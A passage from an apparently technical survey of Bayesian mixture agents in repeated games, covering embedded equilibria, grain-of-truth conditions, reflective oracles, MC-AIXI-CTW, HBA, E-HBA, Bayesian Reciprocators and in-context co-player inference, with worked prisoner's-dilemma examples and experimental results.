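c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

For example, suppose the prior over policies assigns probability 1/2 to permanent defection, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the other remaining policies. With α = 0.25, play begins as follows.

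| Round | m before the round | c | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.35 | Cooperate |

The agents are copies, so their actions keep matching, c never falls, and they cooperate in every later round. If α is 0.2 or less, c never rises above 1/3 and they defect forever, because this prior gives permanent defection enough weight to explain the matches without copying. In either case, both agents have a grain of truth as long as the prior includes the policy they end up following.

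### Embedded equilibria

Two copies that cooperate in a single round are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain 1 by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best according to its own forecasts ρ(b | h, a), and these forecasts are correct along the path of play. In the ε-version, the forecasts can be slightly wrong, but the probability an agent assigns to any future event must be within ε of that event's probability under the actual policies.

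Their main convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which all players see every move and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each player follows an exactly optimal policy for its mixture of universes. It also assumes that the mixture gives every history positive probability and has a grain of truth, which here means that it gives positive weight to the player's own policy together with everyone else's. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this one allows a player to believe that the other players' moves are correlated with each other and with its own.

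The exact version needs an extra step. Once two agents are certain that both will cooperate, each assigns probability zero to its own defection, so Bayes' rule does not determine what defecting would imply about the other player's action. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use a sequence of slightly less certain beliefs. If the remaining probability, however small, is on mutual defection, defecting implies that the other player defects too, so the agent expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and prefers to cooperate. If the remaining probability is instead on the agent defecting alone, defecting implies a payoff of 4, so the agent prefers to defect, even though both sequences lead to the same predictions about what will happen.

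In an embedded equilibrium, all the players know a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, such as those in which both players run the same program. Each player uses this distribution to work out what the others would do if it took an action that it never actually takes. If the distribution keeps the others' policies fixed, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | What each policy is optimal for | What a player expects from the others if it deviates |
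|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' actual policies | The same policies as before |
| Subjective | The player's beliefs, which are correct along the path of play | Whatever it believes, but their current moves do not depend on its own |
| Subjective embedded | The player's beliefs, which are correct along the path of play | Whatever it believes, and their current moves may depend on its own |
| Embedded | Actual play, supplemented by a commonly known distribution | Whatever the distribution implies |

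An embedded equilibrium also differs from a correlated equilibrium, where a player who disobeys the shared signal still expects the others to obey it. In an embedded equilibrium, a player's deviation can change what it expects the others to do.

Kalai and Lehrer go from a subjective equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium with the same play. The same step does not always work for embedded equilibria, because some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium matches. Meulemans and colleagues assume that all the players have the same mixture when they prove that play converges to approximate embedded equilibrium play. The two copies above meet this condition, but unrelated agents generally do not.

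In an unknown game, an ordinary mixture agent can reach the same cooperation without predicting its own actions. One of its models can be an environment that copies the agent's action and gives the corresponding reward. AIXI's class already contains this environment, which takes only a short program. Meulemans and colleagues show that if this model has weight α, the agent comes to cooperate with its copy for the same values of α as before. However, it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. An agent that predicts its own actions can cooperate with a copy without this false belief.

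### Whether simplicity favours copies

The weight α was arbitrary in the example. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes makes it large, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents of similar complexity. They measure the link between a universe's policy π and its environment ν by

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

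S is zero if the prior treats the policy and environment as unrelated, and positive if they share structure. Its average over the prior is the mutual information between the two. With AIXI-style weights, S is roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every reference computer, S has no upper bound across universes, so a universal prior is always coupled.

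Coupling can also help prediction. The bound on the agent's total prediction error is ln(1/w(λ)) when it predicts policy and environment together, and ln(1/(w(π) · w(ν))) when it predicts them separately. The difference is S, if S is defined with natural logarithms. But these are only upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that a strongly coupled prior can lead to the same predictions as one that isn't strongly coupled.

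The theorem does not show that α is large. For example, if a policy takes 500 bits to specify, a universe that runs it for both players might take 520, with 20 for the instruction to run the program twice. A universe that pairs it with one particular unrelated policy of the same length takes about 1,000 bits, so the universe with the copy has about 2^480 times as much weight. But there are about 2^500 possible unrelated policies, and the universes containing them together outweigh the one with the copy by about a million to one. The copy's share of the total weight therefore depends on the length of the instruction, which varies with the reference computer, and not on the length of the policy.

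Twenty matching moves could offset odds of a million to one if each had an even chance of matching by accident. But permanent defection is a very short program, so matching defections are weak evidence of copying. In the earlier example, even a prior probability of one in five was not enough. Whether agents with a simplicity prior would cooperate with their copies therefore depends on details that the theorem does not specify.

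### Two ways to secure a grain of truth

The convergence theorems require a class of universes that includes agents that reason about the class itself. Meulemans and colleagues construct two such classes, the first of which consists of the universes that programs with access to a reflective oracle can generate. Some program with this access computes a mixture over the class and the optimal policy for that mixture, so the class includes any computable game between agents that run such programs. In general games, players may receive different observations, and their private histories act like the signals in a correlated equilibrium. The agents converge to a correlated version of the subjective embedded equilibrium.

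The second class uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program, but the oracle behind the inductor answers questions only about one mixture of programs, which may themselves consult that oracle. Given a history of bits, it reports whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1, or 0, is greater than p. Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

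The inductor is closer than a reflective oracle to the universal predictor on which AIXI is based, because it leaves out the probability that is missing when a program never produces its next bit. A reflective oracle may assign that probability to either value. But the inductor restricts the programs and the agents more. Before outputting each bit, a program must limit how many queries it will make, and it must choose this limit without consulting the oracle. The agents therefore can't plan exactly over an endless future. They instead plan a growing number of steps ahead with shrinking errors, which is enough for an approximate version of the convergence theorem.

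Agents that use the same inductor also share its prior, whereas agents that use the same reflective oracle can have different priors. It is not known whether each prior has only one inductor. It is unclear why strangers would share an oracle, and even less clear why they would share an inductor, since they would then have to share a prior as well.

### Beliefs that experience cannot test

Whether an embedded agent cooperates depends on what it thinks its own defection would reveal. Once it always cooperates, it gets no more evidence about what defecting would reveal. When the game is unknown, beliefs about untried actions can justify almost any behavior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any game and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The same holds for ordinary subjective equilibria, so the problem exists with or without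 self-prediction.

An agent that knows the game cannot have false beliefs about payoffs, but if it always cooperates, it still cannot tell an exact copy of itself from an unconditional cooperator. If it gives the copy a weight of 0.4, which is above the threshold of 1/3, it cooperates forever, even if defecting would earn it 4 per round instead of 3.

Other players can take advantage of this. For example, an agent might assume that the other player matches its moves with some fixed probability, estimate that probability by Laplace's rule, and cooperate when the estimate is above 2/3. An opponent who knows this can match the agent's first 20 moves and then cooperate in seven of every ten rounds, whatever the agent does. The estimate falls towards 0.7 but stays above 2/3, so the agent keeps cooperating.

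| | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Agent | 2.1 |
| Opponent | 3.3 |
| Agent, if it always defected instead | 3.1 |

The agent correctly predicts that the other player will cooperate about 70% of the time, but it wrongly expects the other player to match a defection 70% of the time too. An agent that considers only exact copies is safer, because a single mismatch refutes the hypothesis. An impostor could imitate this agent through the two opening defections in the earlier example and defect again in round 3, but that would reduce the agent's payoff by only 1, and the agent would never cooperate with that player again. However, the agent would also stop cooperating with a real near-copy after one mismatch.

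An agent can test the belief by defecting now and then and checking whether the other player does the same, but the result depends on how it chooses the rounds for these tests. If two copies choose them by private coin tosses, they rarely test in the same round, so each usually finds that the other did not match its defection. If they follow the same fixed rule, they always defect together. Douglas and colleagues' deterministic and randomly exploring bandit learners differed in the same way. The random test measures whether the agent's move influences the other player's, which is what a causal reasoner wants to know. It does not measure what a deliberate defection would reveal, which is what an evidential reasoner wants to know, because a coin toss decides when the agent defects.

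## Experiments with approximate and neural mixture agents

The agents in the convergence theorems need an oracle, so nobody can run them. Poland and Hutter's AIξ did run, but its models had a memory of only one round. Later programs have used richer model classes, and some of these programs have played against agents that learn.

### Context trees and sampled futures

AIXI mixes over all programs and examines every possible future. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2009) replaces both with methods that an ordinary workstation can handle. A companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), presents the result as the first practical agent built from the theory of AIXI. The agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW, after its two methods, Monte Carlo planning and context tree weighting.

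The agent writes its actions and percepts as a string of bits. Each model is a tree that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree may look only at the last bit, while another looks further back if the last bit was 1. If a context that a tree distinguishes has occurred n times and a 1 followed k times, the tree predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). Smaller trees have larger prior weights.

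There are 458,330 such trees with a maximum depth of five bits. Context tree weighting calculates their exact mixture without listing them. At each branching point of the largest tree, it averages two probabilities for the bits seen there. One comes from that point's own tally, and the other is the product of the averages at the two branches below. A new bit affects only the points along one path, so the work per bit grows with the depth of the tree, not the number of trees.

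For example, suppose the bits are an opponent's moves and the maximum depth is one. There are then two equally weighted trees, one that doesn't condition on earlier moves and one that conditions on the previous move. If the opponent alternates for eight moves after its opening move, the odds favour the second tree by 70 to 1. The two fictitious-play agents that never coordinated could not detect this pattern.

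To plan, the agent samples imaginary futures from its mixture. In each one it favours actions that did well in earlier samples, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It updates its trees during each sample and undoes the updates afterwards, so its plans allow for what it would learn, as a Bayes-optimal agent's do. Because these plans extend only a few steps ahead, Veness and colleagues also made the agent act at random some of the time during training, with a probability that fell slowly. In rock-paper-scissors this probability was still about 90% after 10,000 rounds. They then switched the random actions off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps.

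| Game | Opponent | Training steps | Average reward | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Repeats rock after winning with it, otherwise random | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Fixed equilibrium strategy | 5 million | 0.06 | 1/18, or about 0.056 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Random moves | 500,000 | 0.60 | Below 0.67 |

Kuhn poker is a betting game with three cards. In tic-tac-toe a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no agent can average more than 2/3 per move.

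The result in rock-paper-scissors requires planning. In an ordinary round every move has an expected reward of zero, but an agent that always shows scissors loses to rock a third of the time. The opponent then repeats rock, and the agent beats it with paper. The agent therefore gets one certain win every four rounds on average, which gives an average reward of 0.25 per round. An agent that moved at random in ordinary rounds and only exploited the repeated rocks would average 0.10. A simpler planner with the same model, which sampled futures without building a search tree, averaged 0.20.

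None of these opponents learns, however. The poker opponent has no weakness to exploit, but it does not adjust to the agent either. In 2026, Kim and Lee tested a context-tree version of AIQI against the same rock-paper-scissors opponent and on Kuhn poker, so fixed opponents remain a common test for approximations of universal agents.

Veness and colleagues' guarantees cover environments whose rules never change and depend on a limited number of recent steps, so they don't cover a player who tallies all past moves. The training method would also be a problem against a learner, because the learner would see mostly random play while forming its beliefs about the agent.

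### A posterior over types of player

MC-AIXI-CTW has no built-in representation of other players. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) instead gives its agent, HBA, a short list of policies, called types, that the other player might follow. A type can be a fixed rule or a learning algorithm. HBA updates a posterior over the types and plans a best reply to their mixture. It is therefore a mixture agent with a few models, apart from approximations in its planning.

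If every player uses HBA and each player's list contains the others' true types, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that play converges to a Nash equilibrium. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also argue that HBA plays optimally against copies of itself. But HBA's list would then have to contain HBA itself, including that same list, which is the grain of truth problem again.

Under Bayes' rule, a single move to which a type gave zero probability eliminates that type for good. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested a posterior that adds the probabilities a type gave to recent moves instead of multiplying them. Suppose tit for tat and a type that flips a fair coin have equal priors, and the other player has moved as tit for tat would in nine of the last ten rounds. If all ten rounds count equally, the sums are 9 and 5, so tit for tat keeps a weight of 64%. The disadvantage is that the agent never becomes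 certain, since even a perfect record would raise tit for tat only to 2/3.

They tried both versions in a foraging game, where players on a grid collect food and some items take several players to lift. The largest test had three players, eight items of food and 1,000 games. HBA's types were four fixed rules, such as going to the nearest food. Its partners followed similar rules with limited sight, or one of two learning algorithms, so HBA's types never included a partner's true type. Each partner also had a 20% chance of being one that switched type every 10 to 30 steps.

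HBA still completed 83% of the games, while three algorithms that had to learn about their partners from scratch completed 73% to 75%. In completed games, HBA's payoff per step was more than twice theirs when it used the ordinary posterior and more than three times theirs when it used the posterior that favours recent moves. Six people who played the same games completed all of them.

The learning partners were easy to predict. HBA's posterior often concentrated on the rule of heading for the nearest food, because the learners had learned to behave roughly that way and mostly ignored the other agents. The model was wrong, but it was good enough because it was close to the truth, as Berk's result would suggest. The experiment therefore supports using well-chosen types, but it is weak evidence about partners who adapt to the agent.

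HBA has also been tested against people, who do adapt. At a science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors played 20 rounds against either HBA or a simpler algorithm, 186 of them in the prisoner's dilemma and 241 in rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, HBA earned about as much as the simpler algorithm, but the combined payoff of the two players was significantly higher with HBA, so the benefit went mainly to the people. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that HBA influenced what people expected of it, until both sides cooperated. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won significantly more often than its human opponents or the simpler algorithm did.

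### When the true type is missing

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *E-HBA*, tested the grain of truth directly by running the same contests with and without the true type on the list. They also proposed a way to limit the damage when it is missing. E-HBA works with any master algorithm that chooses experts by their past payoffs. It replaces the past average of each expert with

(1 − C) · past average + C · predicted average

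For the prediction, E-HBA simulates the expert for five rounds against the current mixture of types. To calculate C, a measure of confidence between 0 and 1, it divides the probability each type gave to the actual move in each round by the probability the type gave to its most likely move, then averages over types and rounds. If a type gives cooperation a probability of 0.8 and the other agent defects, the type scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A type that gives both moves equal probability always scores 1, so E-HBA can have full confidence in a type that doesn't help predict moves, a weakness Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge.

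The researchers tested E-HBA on 78 different games with two moves per player, playing each game ten times for 5,000 rounds. In each match, E-HBA had five experts and five types, which the researchers generated automatically. The opponent was either another generated policy or a fictitious player, which learns from E-HBA's moves.

| | True type on the list | True type missing |
|---|---|---|
| HBA | Best in all experiments | Often played at random |
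| Master algorithms with E-HBA | Significantly better than without it, by up to 15% | Mostly about the same as without it |

E-HBA helped against both kinds of opponent when the true type was on the list. This agrees with the theory, in which a learner is no harder to predict than any other agent if the model class contains it. The largest gain, 15%, was for De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm. E-HBA often gave a master algorithm a higher payoff than the best single expert, because it could switch experts when the opponent was about to change.

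HBA did so badly without the true type partly because the opponent's moves could rule out all five types, which left the posterior undefined. Adding a type that gave every move a positive probability would have prevented this, though that type might not have predicted much. E-HBA avoided the problem because its confidence fell and it went back to relying on past payoffs. However, two master algorithms that use total payoffs sometimes did significantly worse with E-HBA.

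Having the correct type also helps little if the agent does not plan far enough ahead. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a player in the prisoner's dilemma who cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in the last four rounds. After mutual defection, with the payoffs used here, a permanent cooperator earns 3 from this player over five rounds and a permanent defector earns 5. Cooperating earns more only over seven or more rounds. With the planning horizon used in the experiments, E-HBA would therefore predict that defecting is better even if it had the player's exact type.

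### Inferring what other players value

The types so far describe behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that infers what other players value and uses this to predict what they will do. It also changes its own goals in response. The Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

own reward + b · the other player's reward

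where b is its current belief that the other player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 3, so it cooperates when 3b is above 1. The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for the embedded agent that suspected it was playing a copy. That agent cooperated because its own move was evidence about the other's, whereas the Reciprocator cooperates because it values the other's reward.

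To interpret a defection, the agent has to consider what the other player believed about it, since a Reciprocator also defects against someone it believes is selfish. This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each player assume that the other holds the beliefs an onlooker would form from everything both players saw. The method depends on the players seeing the same events. When everyone watches everyone else and each pair meets only once, selfish players take over if 7.5% or more of observations are wrong.

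Occasional mistakes in carrying out a move do less harm. Suppose 2.5% of moves go wrong, and the agent gives prior weights of 1/2 to its own type, 1/4 to purely selfish players and 1/4 to purely altruistic players. If the other player defects in the first round, the weight of the agent's own type falls to about 2.5%, and the agent stops cooperating. If the same defection follows one round of mutual cooperation, the two moves cancel out as evidence, so the weight returns to 1/2 and the agent continues to cooperate.

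In the simulations, ten players met in pairs, and the types that earned more became more common over the generations. Each interaction used a newly generated game. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, they remained the most common at error rates of up to almost 30%. Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma also included tit for tat and other simple strategies. The cooperative strategies among these failed once more than 10% of moves were errors, while the Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate.

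The Reciprocator updates by Bayes' rule over its types and often plays against other agents that do the same, but it considers only the current round, and its goal is not simply its own reward. Its prior includes every kind of player in the tournament, so it has a grain of truth by design. The selfish player doesn't plan ahead either, so it always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish mixture agent with a long horizon would have reason to cooperate with Reciprocators, but the results do not show how it would have fared.

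### Neural networks that learn during a game

A neural network can approximate Bayesian updating without being given a list of types. Suppose it trains on many games against varied opponents, and its loss for each move is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that move. Its average loss is lowest if its forecasts equal the true probabilities given the history. These are the forecasts of a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the distribution of training opponents. During a game, the network's weights can stay fixed while its forecasts change with the history, which researchers call in-context learning.

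Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of this kind in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The networks played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against fixed players. Each fixed player responded only to the previous round, with probabilities of cooperating that the researchers drew uniformly at random. Apart from the opening move, the fixed players match AIξ's models and are drawn from AIξ's prior, so a network that learned to predict them as well as possible would use Laplace's rule. The networks received no indication of whom they were playing.

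The researchers compared two learning algorithms. A2C makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected, and it has no explicit model of the other player. The other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents. Its network predicts its own actions as well as percepts, and the agent chooses action a after history h with a probability proportional to

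p(a | h) · exp(0.01 · Q(h, a))

Here p is the network's prediction of its own action, and Q is its estimate, from simulations, of the reward over the next 15 rounds. If Q is 10 higher for one action than for another, the odds of the first over the second rise by only about 11%. The researchers first train the network on 200,000 games between fixed players. After another 20,000 games, they retrain it on all the games so far, so that it learns to predict the improved behaviour. They repeat this 30 times.

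Both algorithms learned to cooperate with other learning networks. Weis and colleagues report these results as training curves over ten random seeds, not as cooperation rates. Both algorithms ended in mutual defection in two further experiments. In one, the researchers told the networks at the start of each game whom they were facing. In the other, the researchers removed the fixed players.

### How varied opponents could produce cooperation

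Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. If an agent has learned to find the best reply to any opponent, an opponent can manipulate it by making cooperation only just worthwhile. In the report's standard prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner might answer cooperation with cooperation 40% of the time and always answer defection with defection. The agent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns it 1.2 per round instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting, while the extortioner earns 3.6.

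If two extortioners meet, each gets more reward by cooperating with the other than by defecting. As each adapts to the other, both cooperate more. Training then reinforces this change from one game to the next.

The researchers tested the steps separately. A PPI network that had trained only against fixed players adapted to each new opponent within a game. When they froze this network and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort it. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. With A2C, the second network earned about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. With PPI it earned only about 0.9, which was more than its opponent earned but slightly less than it would have earned under mutual cooperation. The move from extortion to cooperation was less reliable with A2C, since some pairs returned to defection after learning to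 cooperate.

These experiments show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but they don't establish that it is the main cause when all the players train together. Telling a network whom it faces removes the need to infer this, but it also lets the network treat learners differently from fixed players, so behavior it learned against fixed players may not carry over. That behavior might include cooperating with anyone who returns cooperation, and two networks that do this could come to cooperate without extortion. Weis and colleagues do have some direct evidence for their explanation. Partway through the mixed training, both kinds of network tried to extort other learners early in a game, and cooperation increased afterwards.

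When the researchers removed the fixed players, they also replaced PPI's initial training data with games of random moves, so either change could have led it to defect. A2C had no such initial training and also defected, which makes it more likely that the varied opponents made the difference. But the researchers chose A2C's settings by searching for those that performed best, and all the experiments used one game with one set of payoffs. They don't show whether varied opponents would have the same effect in other games such as chicken, where an agent that readily adapts tends to give way.

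PPI is closer to a mixture agent than A2C is, but its forecasts are limited by its network and training data, and it shifts its policy gradually instead of taking the best action. Weis and colleagues prove that if PPI agents reach a stable point at which their predictions are perfect, their behaviour is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they do not prove that training reaches such a point. Perfect predictions also do not constrain what an agent expects from actions it never takes. Weis and colleagues therefore assume that the agent expects any such action to bring the lowest possible reward forever, which is what an agent with a dogmatic prior expects from leaving its favoured policy.
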